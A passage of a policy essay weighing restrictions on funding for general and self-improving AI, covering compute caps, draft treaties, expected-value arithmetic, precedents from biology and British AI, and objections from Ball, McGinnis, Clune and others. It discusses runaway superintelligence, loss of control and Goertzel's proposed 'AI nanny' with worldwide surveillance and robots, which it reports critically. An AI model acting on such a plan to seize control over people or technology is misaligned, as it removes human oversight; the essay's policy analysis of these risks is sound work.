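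Recent proposals mostly limit compute. Aguirre would cap the total computation behind any AI output at 10^27 operations, a hundred times the level at which the Sanders bill would pause training. He would also limit AI to 10^20 operations a second, so that it could not run too fast for the people in charge to keep up. Developers of highly capable, general and autonomous systems would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if nobody proved them at fault. The most capable systems would also need a licence.

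*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from MIRI. Under it, the United States and China would lead a group of countries in limiting the size of training runs and banning dangerous research, while people keep using today's safe applications. Verification is central to the plan because the two countries don't trust each other. Scher and his colleagues admit that the political will for it does not yet exist. In a Scientific American opinion piece, *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, the scholar Tamlyn Hunt calls for a global pause on new frontier models during a public debate about safety.

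| Proposal | What it would limit | Does it limit money? | Until when? |
|---|---|---|---|
| University boards, in Sotala and Yampolskiy | Research on general AI | Yes, as one option | Each board decides |
| Aguirre | Compute for training and running AI | No, though liability could put off investors | Until science and institutions can make general AI safe |
| Barnett and Scher | Frontier development and use | No | Until the field has justified confidence in safety |
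| Scher and colleagues | Scale of training, and dangerous research | No | Until development can proceed without catastrophic risk |
| If Anyone Builds It | Research towards superintelligence | No | For as long as the world resembles today's |
| Scientific American | New frontier models | No | Until people have debated safety |

Advocates of restrictions would rather limit compute than money because governments can count compute. Aguirre notes that a single company makes the machines that etch advanced chips, and another manufactures most of the chips, so a government could enforce a cap through a handful of firms. Money is much harder to follow, since an investment in Amazon could pay for a training run or a warehouse.

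These authors give reasons to slow general AI, but hardly any for doing so by restricting money. Anyone who favours funding restrictions has to supply those reasons. One possible reason is that a funder can act alone, while MIRI's proposed treaty needs the United States and China to agree.

### How much would a restriction have to achieve?

A restriction is worth having if the loss it can expect to prevent is greater than its cost:

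probability × effectiveness × loss > cost

Probability here is the chance of a disastrous runaway without the restriction, and effectiveness is the share of that chance which the restriction removes. As an illustration only, suppose that the loss is 1,000, the cost is 1 and the probability is 1%. At 5% effectiveness, the restriction fails:

0.01 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 0.5

At 50%, it succeeds:

0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 5

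The break-even effectiveness is 10%. Raising the probability to 10% and leaving effectiveness at 5% would also give 5, so effectiveness matters as much as probability, although most of the public argument is about probability.

The cost of a restriction also matters, and more effective restrictions tend to cost more. Ending public grants for general AI would leave nearly all the money in place, so it might remove only 1% of the risk. In the illustration, that reduction is worth 0.1, so ending the grants would make sense only if it cost less than 0.1. A worldwide cap on compute might remove half the risk, but it would cost far more than ending the grants.

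### What follows from ignorance?

Not understanding something is, by itself, a poor reason to restrict it. Doctors don't fully understand how general anaesthetics work, but they use them every day because long experience has shown how patients respond. Nobody has such experience with superintelligence. Aguirre adds that ignorance usually slows engineers down. A company cannot build a better aircraft without learning more about flight, but it can build a more powerful AI without learning how the AI works. AI therefore lacks some protection that most fields have.

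Not knowing the probability can strengthen the case for restriction. If, in the same illustration, the probability could be either 0.1% or 10%, and both seem equally likely, the average is 5.05%. Nearly all of that average comes from the 10% possibility. At 5% effectiveness, the restriction is now worth about 2.5, well above its cost. A cautious person might settle on 1%, which is ten times the lower figure and a tenth of the higher one, but would then undervalue the restriction.

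Nobody knows how effective a restriction would be either, and it could increase the risk. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a "hardware overhang", in which chips improve faster than AI software, so that when somebody writes the software for general AI, there is already enough cheap hardware to run thousands or millions of copies. A restriction that delayed the software but not the chips could create an overhang and make the eventual takeoff more sudden. For this reason, some researchers in their survey wanted more investment in general AI early on, while the hardware was still primitive enough to keep progress gradual.

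If a restriction is as likely to raise the risk by 5% as to lower it by 5%, its expected benefit is zero, however large the possible loss. Developers already use vast numbers of chips, so the overhang of unused chips may matter less than it did when Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote. But a funding restriction would still work better if it covered chips as well as software.

The survey also describes a treaty proposal that handles uncertainty about the risk more carefully. A body of experts would decide whether there was a "reasonable level of concern" about a line of research, and if so, states would have to regulate it or temporarily prohibit it. This standard would require reasons for concern but not proof of danger.

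### Cures that come later

Precaution also means considering the harm of delay. General AI might be able to cure diseases, and if so, some people would die waiting for the cures. Barnett and Scher list delayed benefits among the drawbacks of a halt, and Aguirre calls the delay "a real cost".

Aguirre answers that narrow tools could provide most of the same benefits, since they can help biologists and doctors without replacing them. If some benefits require general AI, he argues, people can have them later, once they know how to build it safely, whereas a disaster would be permanent. He claims that almost everyone would still share in the rewards, but that can't be right if the delay is long, because many people alive today would die in the meantime.

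About 60 million people die each year. If, for illustration, general AI would have prevented 1% of those deaths, a restriction that delayed it by ten years would lead to six million more deaths. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people is equivalent, on average, to 80 million deaths. Removing 5% of that risk would save four million lives, fewer than the six million lost to the delay, but removing 50% would save 40 million. Counting future generations would favour restriction, while counting the further discoveries that general AI might make would favour speed. The delay would also lead to fewer deaths if narrow AI could prevent some of them, so it matters a good deal whether a restriction leaves narrow AI alone.

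A halt also carries lasting dangers. Barnett and Scher rate the halt they propose as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, but medium-risk for locking in a bad regime, since a government could abuse the power to shut projects down. *If Anyone Builds It* replies that governments already ban technologies such as chemical weapons, and that nuclear treaties didn't lead to totalitarianism. It also proposes that the ban apply to governments, which would prevent a state from keeping the technology for itself.

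### Small chances of vast losses

If the assumed loss can be as large as anyone likes, the formula can justify almost anything. Suppose the loss is a trillion and the restriction costs 1. Even with a one-in-a-billion probability of the loss and an effectiveness of 1%, the restriction is worth 10, ten times its cost. But there may also be a one-in-a-billion chance that only general AI could save humanity from some future plague. The same arithmetic would then justify rejecting the restriction.

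The advocates mostly answer that the probability isn't small. Barnett and Scher think the present course has "a high likelihood of catastrophe". *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that the bar for state intervention should not be low, but maintains that superintelligence easily clears it. If they are right, the problem disappears, because a likely loss doesn't have to be astronomical to justify action.

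But this answer changes the argument, because someone who calls catastrophe likely claims to know a good deal about the process and has to defend that claim against people like Thorstad. A poorly understood risk supports only a wide range of probabilities. The two positions are partly compatible, since a person can be confident that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence but unsure when or whether one will arrive. Still, an advocate of restrictions who says the risk is too poorly understood to give it a probability can't then rely on a high one.

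Sotala and Yampolskiy offer a more modest defence. If an asteroid capable of destroying civilisation hits the Earth once in 100,000 years, the chance of an impact in the next century is about 0.1%, and people still think preventing one is worth studying. They thought general AI was much more likely than that to arrive within a century. The comparison is a good argument for studying the risk, but not for restricting general AI. Looking for asteroids costs little and takes nothing away from anyone, which is not true of a restriction.

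### Moving the money

A funder who takes the danger seriously but doubts that cutting funding would do much could redirect it instead. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss this as differential intellectual progress, which means advancing the knowledge that reduces a risk ahead of the knowledge that increases it. The funder would pay for narrow AI and for research on monitoring and controlling AI before paying for more capable general systems.

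Moving money from general AI to safety research costs little, because the money still buys something useful. It also suits public and charitable funders, whose budgets are small compared with the companies'. Withdrawing $1 billion from general AI would hardly affect the companies, but the same sum could employ 2,000 safety researchers for a year at $500,000 each.

The case for narrow AI is strongest in science. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into the language model GPT-4. He also cites the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's size could support 20 or 30 years of strong growth without larger models. But some narrow jobs need broad knowledge. Self-driving cars have been hard to make reliable partly because a driver has to understand so much of the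 world. Narrow tools can also speed up AI research, so a funder would have to check what each tool was for.

Money for safety can end up paying for general AI. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed an organisation that would act like a venture capitalist, funding teams to build safe general AI and dropping any that failed to make progress. Scientific American observes that OpenAI and Anthropic also began as attempts to make AI safer, and both are now frontier developers. It can be hard to tell which research reduces the risk. Better communication networks, for example, might give a dangerous AI more machines to attack or make those machines more resilient.

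In the same article, Hunt objects that safety research encourages developers to continue in the belief that somebody will solve the problem in time. He thinks no solution can be more than probable, and that a superintelligence would exploit any gap. Yampolskiy agreed about the gaps but thought the research might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%. Hunt suggested an increase from one in a trillion to two in a trillion. If the loss at stake is 1,000, Yampolskiy's increase is worth 10 and Hunt's is worth a billionth. Neither man offered a calculation to support his probabilities, so they are evidence of little beyond how much the two disagree.

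Hunt's worry applies mainly to safety work that makes the next model easier to release. A funder can avoid much of it by paying for work that doesn't depend on building stronger systems, such as independent monitoring, ways to verify a treaty, or experiments on whether the improvement loop can sustain itself. Sotala and Yampolskiy also endorse Yudkowsky's argument for starting such research early. It might show that whole classes of AI design are unsafe, and investors would do better to learn that before paying for them.

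## What happened when funding was restricted in other fields?

Funders and scientists have held back whole lines of research before. Three of the best-known cases are in biology, and a fourth is British AI research in the 1970s, which lost funding because it had achieved too little. None closely matches general AI today, but they give some idea of what a funding restriction can do.

| Research | Main objection | Main payer at the time | What stopped | How long |
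|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Microbes with new genes might escape | Governments | Some experiments, at scientists' own request | Seven months, then conditions on grants |
| Embryonic stem cells | The work destroys embryos | Private donors and companies, then also governments | US federal money for new cell lines | 2001–2009 |
| More dangerous pathogens | An accident might start a pandemic | The US government | US federal money for certain experiments | 2014–2017, and again since 2025 |
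| British AI | Poor results | The British state | Many research grants | About ten years |

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into DNA from another, and they called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked him what would happen if the bacterium got out.

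In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until somebody had tried to evaluate the hazards. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Berg and colleagues admitted that they were judging a potential risk, because hardly any experimental data existed. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everybody observed the moratorium.

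The pause in some recombinant DNA experiments lasted until February 1975, when about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California. The organisers' *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most of the work go ahead, with stricter containment for more dangerous experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned this approach into guidelines that its grant holders had to follow.

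The seven months gave scientists time to agree on rules, but they learned little about the danger until later. At the end of the 1970s, NIH scientists working under the strictest containment put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into gut bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria. The live bacteria did not infect the mice. Berg had asked people to defer this kind of experiment, so a permanent ban would have prevented a test that helped show the fear was exaggerated. NIH relaxed its rules in stages from the late 1970s, and no known disaster followed.

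The guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money, although many said they would comply. In 1977, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, passed an ordinance that covered every laboratory in the city, whoever funded it.

The rules also affected who first made human insulin in bacteria. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its experiment to Porton Down, a British military research site, to find a laboratory secure enough for work with natural human DNA. Genentech, a young Californian company with private funding, succeeded first using a synthetic gene, which faced much lighter restrictions.

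Some people later called the episode alarmist. In a 1977 television interview quoted in Distillations, a history of science magazine, Berg himself said that it had been right at the time, but that he didn't know whether he would do it again.

### Embryonic stem cells, 2001–2009

Human embryonic stem cells can turn into any kind of cell in the body. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin grew the first lasting cultures of them, known as lines, in 1998. Collecting the cells destroys an embryo a few days old. Congress had already banned federal funding for research that destroyed embryos, so Thomson used private money, including some from the biotechnology company Geron.

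On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cell lines that already existed, but not on any that scientists made later. His government said that more than 60 lines qualified, but only about 20 ever became available to researchers.

The objection to embryonic stem cell research was moral. Both sides understood what happened to the embryo, and no experiment could have settled whether it was wrong. The funding restriction therefore had no natural end point, and it lasted until President Barack Obama, who held different views, lifted it in March 2009.

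Other funders had stepped in long before then. By 2004 Douglas Melton's laboratory at Harvard had made 17 new stem cell lines with private money and shared them with other scientists. In November of that year California's voters approved Proposition 71, which let the state borrow $3 billion for stem cell research over about ten years, an average of about $300 million a year. NIH was then spending about $25 million a year on human embryonic stem cells. The federal limits were a large part of the campaign's case, so they probably helped bring in far more money than they withheld.

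Still, the limits slowed researchers down. Opponents' lawsuits kept California from selling most of its bonds until 2007. Laboratories with both federal and private money often bought two sets of equipment, to avoid using anything the government had paid for on newer stem cell lines. Roger Pedersen, a leading stem cell researcher, left California for Cambridge, England, where the government supported the work.

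In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka found a way to turn ordinary mouse cells into cells similar to embryonic stem cells. Some supporters of the American funding limits believe the limits pushed scientists towards this better method. But Yamanaka worked in Kyoto, where the limits did not apply, and he chose which genes to test largely from earlier embryonic stem cell research.

### Pathogen experiments since 2011

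In 2011 scientists in the Netherlands and the United States made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Minnesota Daily's *New restrictions on germ research* notes that NIH had funded the work. Such experiments are called gain-of-function research because they give a pathogen new abilities. Scientists do them to learn which natural strains to watch and how to prepare vaccines. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic.

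Flu researchers voluntarily paused some H5N1 experiments for about a year. When they resumed, anyone who wanted US government money for certain experiments on H5N1 or 14 other agents faced new requirements, according to *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science* (Malakoff and Enserink, 2013). After a series of accidents at federal laboratories in 2014, the government paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause initially affected about 20 projects, but NIH soon let around half of them continue.

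During this pause the government commissioned a risk assessment from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm. In a report of more than 1,000 pages, the firm compared many kinds of experiment and found that only a small share were much more dangerous than work on natural strains. But it could not reliably estimate how often an altered virus would escape, because laboratories had collected too little data on accidents and human error. The three-year pause did not produce the missing data. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a special review of the riskiest proposals, though very few projects ever went through it.

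The dispute grew after COVID-19, partly because the US had funded work in Wuhan that altered bat viruses. New rules in 2024 would have put more experiments under review, as Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) describes. They were due to take effect on 6 May 2025 but never did. On 5 May, President Trump signed an order telling officials to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to replace the 2024 rules within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

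Funding stopped quickly, but the replacement rules came more than ten months late. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced terminations and suspensions in June 2025. In September, after the deadline had passed, Reason (2025) reported signs that NIH was still funding risky virus research. According to a Chinese article, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), about half of the 40 projects suspended that year concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. So the order may have halted some fairly safe projects while leaving some dangerous ones funded.

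The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared on 20 July. It bans federal funding for research on any biological agent that could have serious consequences for society if the research aims at, or has a substantial risk of producing, one of seven results. These include making the agent spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct agent. An independent board must first review research that might produce such a result.

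The ban is not yet fully implemented. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue detailed guidance, a deadline that passed on 17 November 2026, and another gives them 180 days, until 16 January 2027. The 2025 suspensions continue until the guidance and the reviews are in place. The law firm Jones Day (2026) summarised the policy in a newsletter on 17 November but mentioned no guidance.

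Even people who want tighter controls are unsure what the new definition covers. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing critic of these experiments, thinks the results could "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (Society of Environmental Journalists, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology says the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

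### British AI after the Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's academic AI research, asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of the field. In *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*, published in 1973, he saw some value in automating practical tasks and in using computers to study the brain. He was much more critical of general-purpose robots, which were supposed to connect the two. He argued that programs that did well on toy problems failed on real ones because the number of possibilities they had to search grew explosively.

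Lighthill was worried about waste rather than danger, and he understood the weaknesses of the existing methods fairly well. After his report, the Council cut its support, and AI research continued at only a few British universities. Geoffrey Hinton finished his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1978 and went to California after struggling to find work in Britain. He has since warned of an intelligence explosion as one of Chan's co-authors.

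It is hard to say how much of the slump Lighthill caused, because DARPA, the American military research agency, cut its own AI funding at around the same time. Few other funders wanted to make up the loss. Companies had hardly any AI products to sell, and no patient groups were campaigning for AI research.

Large-scale funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey programme, a £350 million plan for advanced computing to which the government contributed about £200 million. Britain changed its mind because it was afraid of falling behind Japan, which had announced an ambitious computing project, and not because of anything it had learned during the cuts. Alvey's organisers called their AI work "intelligent knowledge-based systems", partly because the term "artificial intelligence" had a bad reputation.

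### What it takes for a pause to produce knowledge

People who want to restrict general AI until they understand it better are counting on somebody to study it in the meantime. In these cases, the most useful findings came when somebody planned the research. Berg and his colleagues called a conference when they asked for the moratorium, and NIH later ran a risky experiment under strict conditions to find out how dangerous it was. The 2014 pause led to a long study, but the data most needed for it did not exist.

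A useful pause on self-improving AI would therefore have to allow some of the work it restricts. If a funder stopped every experiment in which AI helps to build AI, nobody could measure how strongly each improvement feeds into the next. The equivalent of NIH's mouse experiment might be a closely watched trial on a small model, with a limit on compute and outsiders present. But although NIH could use mice to learn about a danger to people, researchers may learn little about a much stronger AI model by testing a small one.

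The restricted category also has to be clear enough for people to know whether their work falls within it. Bush's rule for stem cells was clear, because anyone could check when a laboratory had made a line. But it was arbitrary, since one line could qualify for funding while an identical line made a day later did not. The definitions of dangerous pathogen research have been much harder to apply, because a scientist has to predict what an experiment will produce before doing it. The government has also changed them repeatedly, from a list of agents to three kinds of virus and then to anything that could cause serious harm.

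Like the stem cell rule, a limit on training compute is fairly easy to check but arbitrary near the cutoff. A rule against runaway self-improvement would be more like the pathogen rules, because developers would have to guess whether a new training method will speed up later research, and often they won't know.

### Is self-improving AI like gain-of-function research?

The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, calls recursive self-improvement digital gain-of-function research, according to Metaverse Imagen's *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?*, an anonymous write-up of his arguments. He asks why governments strictly regulate biological gain-of-function research, whose risks are real but uncertain, yet have no binding rules for the digital kind, whose risks may be greater. Tegmark debated a ban on superintelligence with Dean Ball, a former White House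 adviser on AI, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026), makes a similar comparison.

The comparison is reasonable as far as the danger goes. In both fields, researchers deliberately make something more capable, partly to learn how to defend against it. Viruses and computer programs can both copy themselves, so an accident in one laboratory could harm people who never agreed to the risk. Experts in both fields also disagree widely about how likely the worst outcome is, and they have little data to settle it.

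But Tegmark's account makes the biological rules sound more binding than they are. American controls on gain-of-function research work mainly through federal funding. According to a footnote in the 2026 policy, stopping all such research in the US would take new legislation. Institutions that receive no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to apply similar oversight, though refusing may make it harder for them to get federal funding later. The policy also does not restrict most purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents on a computer.

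These controls can still have a large effect because governments fund so much of the research. Making a virus more dangerous earns hardly anything, so few companies have a reason to take over if NIH withdraws. Private funding is less rare than it used to be, as cryptocurrency investors have put a lot of money into pandemic research (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). But nobody has yet replaced NIH for pathogen research as California did for stem cells.

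Unlike gain-of-function research, general AI is funded mostly by companies, so a copy of the gain-of-function policy would barely affect the frontier developers. Their position is closer to that of stem cell researchers after 2001, except that they don't need to find new funders.

A public funder can have some influence over research it doesn't pay for. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes biosafety rules that would cover all relevant research at any institution with NIH funding, including projects funded by others. A university would find it hard to refuse, because it might lose grants across its medical school. A government could try a similar approach with AI by buying only from developers that limit automated research in all their work. This would put the most pressure on developers with large government contracts, but a developer with enough private customers could give those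 contracts up.

The Lighthill case shows that AI research can shrink fast when its main funder loses interest. Today the main funders are investors and customers, who are more likely to leave because the products disappoint them than because they are dangerous. A model that speeds up AI research would probably attract more of their money. So private funding may fall when self-improvement is failing and rise when it is working, which is when a safety restriction should cut it.

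Biology also has rules that are a better model for AI than grant conditions are. American law requires anyone who possesses certain dangerous pathogens and toxins to register with the government and accept inspections, whether or not they receive public money. A similar law for AI would regulate who may hold large numbers of advanced chips or train the most capable models. Like the Cambridge ordinance of 1977, it would apply even to companies that fund their own research.

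## Why do others say restrictions are premature?

Calling a restriction premature implies that some evidence would justify it. People who think restrictions are wrong in principle object regardless of the evidence about self-improvement, arguing that rivals would ignore the rules or that governments would misuse them.

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who debated Max Tegmark, mostly argues that it is too early for restrictions. He now works at OpenAI, which a restriction would hurt, though he writes in a personal capacity. He thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years, but he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that "government, especially in a democratic society, is sort of meant to be reactive". Fist and Khan take a similar position in *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They would not slow AI development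 today, but they want the US government to prepare in case it has to later.

In *Accelerating AI* (2010), the law professor John McGinnis objected in principle, arguing that no prohibition could work while states compete for military advantage and that the United States should fund safe AI instead. The policy analyst Adam Thierer favours "permissionless innovation", which, as Winter and Bullock explain in *Radical Optionality*, would limit the government to enforcing existing laws and helping industry regulate itself. A better estimate of r, the returns to research effort, probably wouldn't persuade either of them to support a restriction.

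### The 2025 survey, and what has happened since

In March 2025 AAAI, the AI researchers' association, published a survey of 475 researchers. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. About 70% opposed halting research on general AI until people could fully control it. Full control is a demanding condition, so a researcher could oppose that halt and still favour a milder limit.

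In July 2025 Brookings cited the doubts about scaling to argue that there was "still plenty of time" to solve alignment. It saw no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. Fourteen months later, OpenAI announced its automated research intern, and Anthropic estimated that Claude led a quarter of its research. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems now complete research tasks that take experts hours or days, up from tasks of only a few seconds in 2023. One automated pipeline wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference.

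So Brookings' reason for waiting has not held up. The survey result is harder to judge, because the researchers doubted that scaling alone would be enough, and much of the progress since has come from training models on problems whose answers a program can check. They could still be right. But the survey is 21 months old, so it is a weak guide to what the same people would say about a halt now.

### Weak and strong recursion

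In November 2026, a week after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Ball distinguished weak from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input for making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. Ball considers this normal in the history of technology. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its own successor. As far as he knows, this has never happened. Even people don't do it, since they teach their children but don't design better brains for them.

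Ball accepts METR's findings as good evidence of weak recursion but sees almost no evidence of strong recursion. METR measured a doubled pace on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that Anthropic's staff do most of the specifying. He also thinks compute explains more than METR allows. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Claude uses inference compute (the chips that run finished models) to write code and design experiments, and frontier developers have expanded that enormously too.

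Ball's argument about compute weakens the case that a funding restriction is needed. But if he is right, a restriction would be more likely to work, because developers could not keep accelerating self-improvement without money to buy chips.

The comparison with iron is limited because iron gave smiths better material, but the smiths still had to do the thinking. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about computer chips, which have long helped engineers design better chips. They argue that AI may differ in how much of the work of producing the next generation of AI it could take over.

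Ball's distinction between weak and strong recursion also concerns who directs the research, not how fast it goes. He accepts that weak recursion could bring faster progress in the coming year than ever before, and greater dangers in biology, chemistry and code-breaking. People could still be setting the goals but no longer be able to follow the results. If AI's share of research keeps rising from 26%, there may be no clear point at which weak recursion becomes strong.

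Ball is right that nobody has shown that the self-improvement loop can sustain itself. This is a good reason not to ban the use of AI in AI research altogether, but a much weaker reason to let automation grow without limits, which he does not propose. He wants laws everywhere to keep people in practical control of AI development, and he supports audits, incident reports and outside evaluators inside the largest companies.

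### Can anyone define what to defund?

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) argued that governments would find it prohibitively difficult to tell narrow AI from general AI. They asked how intelligent a search engine that answers questions, a call-centre chatbot or a cleaning robot would have to be before a government banned it. A workshop of a dozen specialists had tried to devise tests for progress towards general AI and reached no definite conclusions. Goertzel and Pitt expected enforcement to be just as hard, because a government that banned AI from financial trading would have to stop a hedge fund programmer from quietly replacing an approved formula with a better learning program.

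Some of this is out of date. A handful of companies now say openly that they are building general AI, and their largest training runs are easy to distinguish from a hedge fund's trading software. But general models now do much of the narrow work. A biologist may use the same Claude model as Anthropic's engineers, so a funder who withdrew money from that model would harm the work of both. Ball fears that policies aimed at self-improvement would stop progress in medicine, which he thinks depends on AI becoming much better at biology. Aguirre answers that narrow tools can provide most of the benefits, but this is true only where somebody has built those tools.

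A rule could avoid much of this problem by restricting what developers do with a model instead of the model itself, so that a hospital could keep using a general model. Fist and Khan propose that the government identify the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. The government would then encourage companies to move staff and chips from that research to safety work and to applied tools such as AlphaFold.

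The difficulty of definition is therefore a strong objection to cutting off funding for general AI as a category, but a weaker one to limiting automated AI research. The boundaries of automated research are not entirely clear either, since an engineer who asks Claude to fix a bug in training code has automated a little AI research. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* considers how to distinguish such routine work from true self-improvement, and which arrangements need stronger safeguards.

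### Rivals who would carry on

McGinnis thought that a country that gave up AI would only increase the incentive for hostile states to develop it. He saw no hope in a treaty either, because the world had failed to stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, which require a large infrastructure, whereas people could do AI research "in a garage". Bill Joy had suggested that scientists take an oath not to work on AI that could displace humanity. McGinnis replied that many would refuse to take it, that governments would not let others keep it, and that even willing scientists could not predict which discoveries would matter.

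His argument about verification was much stronger in 2010 than it is now, because frontier AI now depends on data centres and chips that inspectors could count. Cheaper chips and better algorithms could strengthen his argument again.

The argument is still strong against a restriction by one country alone. If the leading American developers stopped and everyone else continued at the same pace, others would reach today's frontier in about four months, based on the lag Chan and colleagues cite, and then move past it. They might take longer, because some learn from the leaders' models, but the pause would still be too short for much research on the self-improvement loop. A restriction meant to delay development by years needs the cooperation of other countries, or at least control over the chips they use.

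In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued that if the United States stopped developing AI, China and Russia would treat this as an opportunity. He thought nobody could halt technology, but that an AI somewhat more intelligent than people might be able to. He imagined giving such a system worldwide surveillance, an army of robots, and instructions to block dangerous technologies and hand over power within 200 years. His 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, describes this as a way to wait until humanity better understands how to proceed.

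Goertzel wanted the same delay as people who would restrict funding, and for much the same reason, but he would have obtained it by first building a superhuman AI. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* records Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's objection that making such a system safe would require solving most of the problems it was supposed to give people time to solve. That objection seems decisive if self-improvement is as poorly understood as Goertzel believed.

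### Clune's reasons for building it anyway

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia and one of Chan's co-authors, co-founded the start-up Recursive Superintelligence. He writes in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that he has lost sleep over the dangers, and he gives three reasons for continuing. He thinks that superintelligence could cure all diseases and end material scarcity, and that these benefits outweigh the risks. He believes that somebody will inevitably build self-improving AI, so it's better if careful people do it. He also expects the same methods to make AI safer.

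Clune claims that the benefits are greater than the risks, but he estimates neither, so his claim is hard to assess. He also has a financial interest in the answer. His argument from inevitability leaves out timing. Even if somebody is certain to build self-improving AI eventually, another well-funded company could make it arrive sooner, and people who want restrictions are mostly asking for time. Every developer could reason as Clune does, like Conitzer's neighbours who light candles because the people next door are doing it. Inevitability is a good reason for careful people to work on safety, but only a weak reason for them to make AI more capable.

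### Would safety research lose its money too?

Clune's third reason has more evidence. He and his colleagues have built programs that automatically search for a model's unexpected abilities and failures, which helps developers correct them. Ball argues that every frontier developer's safety plan depends on increasingly capable AI to monitor agents, defend computer networks and do alignment research. He thinks making AI safe might become impossible without it. Salib warns that rules aimed at minor dangers could hinder safety breakthroughs and lead people to overlook major dangers.

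Roman Yampolskiy (2013) proposed restricting or banning funding for research that might lead to uncontrolled general AI, but suggested that work on safety and control could continue. McGinnis wanted to fund safety without restricting anything else. Under his plan, panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose projects as the National Institutes of Health chooses medical research, and each project would have to both advance AI and include safeguards. He preferred grants to prizes because the government could not define a safe AI clearly enough to pick a winner. The programme would start small and grow if it worked. Law & Liberty's *Accelerate Rather than Regulate Artificial Intelligence* proposes similar grants, along with green cards for foreign computer scientists.

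An exemption for safety research would meet most of this objection. Safety researchers still have failures to study in existing models, and if a restriction stopped stronger models from being built, nobody would yet need to know how those models fail. The main loss would be the help that better AI could give these researchers. The exemption would have to be broad enough to cover experiments on the self-improvement loop, since they would show whether the restriction is still necessary. It would also have to be narrow enough that a developer couldn't qualify by labeling its next frontier model a safety project. McGinnis's grants, which required every project to advance AI, would be too broad.

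### Favoured companies and governments

Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules "could allow a government to slow R&D at all but a favored company". Even a rule that treats every developer alike could favour the leaders. If everyone has to stop training larger models, the company with the best model on sale keeps its customers, and a challenger with a better idea can't use it. So it is reasonable to be suspicious when the leaders ask for limits. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* links to a report that critics have accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of slowing AI progress. The report's headline is a question about whether the companies' motive is safety or market control.

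Thierer's supporters add that bad rules tend to last. *The negative feedback loop that could 'doom' AI* describes regulations that had unintended consequences and that governments failed to reform. It contrasts them with the mostly hands-off rules under which the internet grew in the 1990s. The failure to reform bad rules is a reason to give every restriction an expiry date. But the internet is a poor guide to a danger that might be irreversible, because the government could correct its mistakes about the internet later.

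Unrestricted self-improvement could also concentrate power. Fist and Khan point out that companies already use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. If progress sped up, the same delay would leave the public further behind. Fist and Khan call this concern speculative, but so is the fear of favouritism. A rule that applies automatically to any developer that passes a published threshold can reduce both risks, and would leave officials less freedom to choose who has to slow down.

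### The alternative in Chan and colleagues' paper

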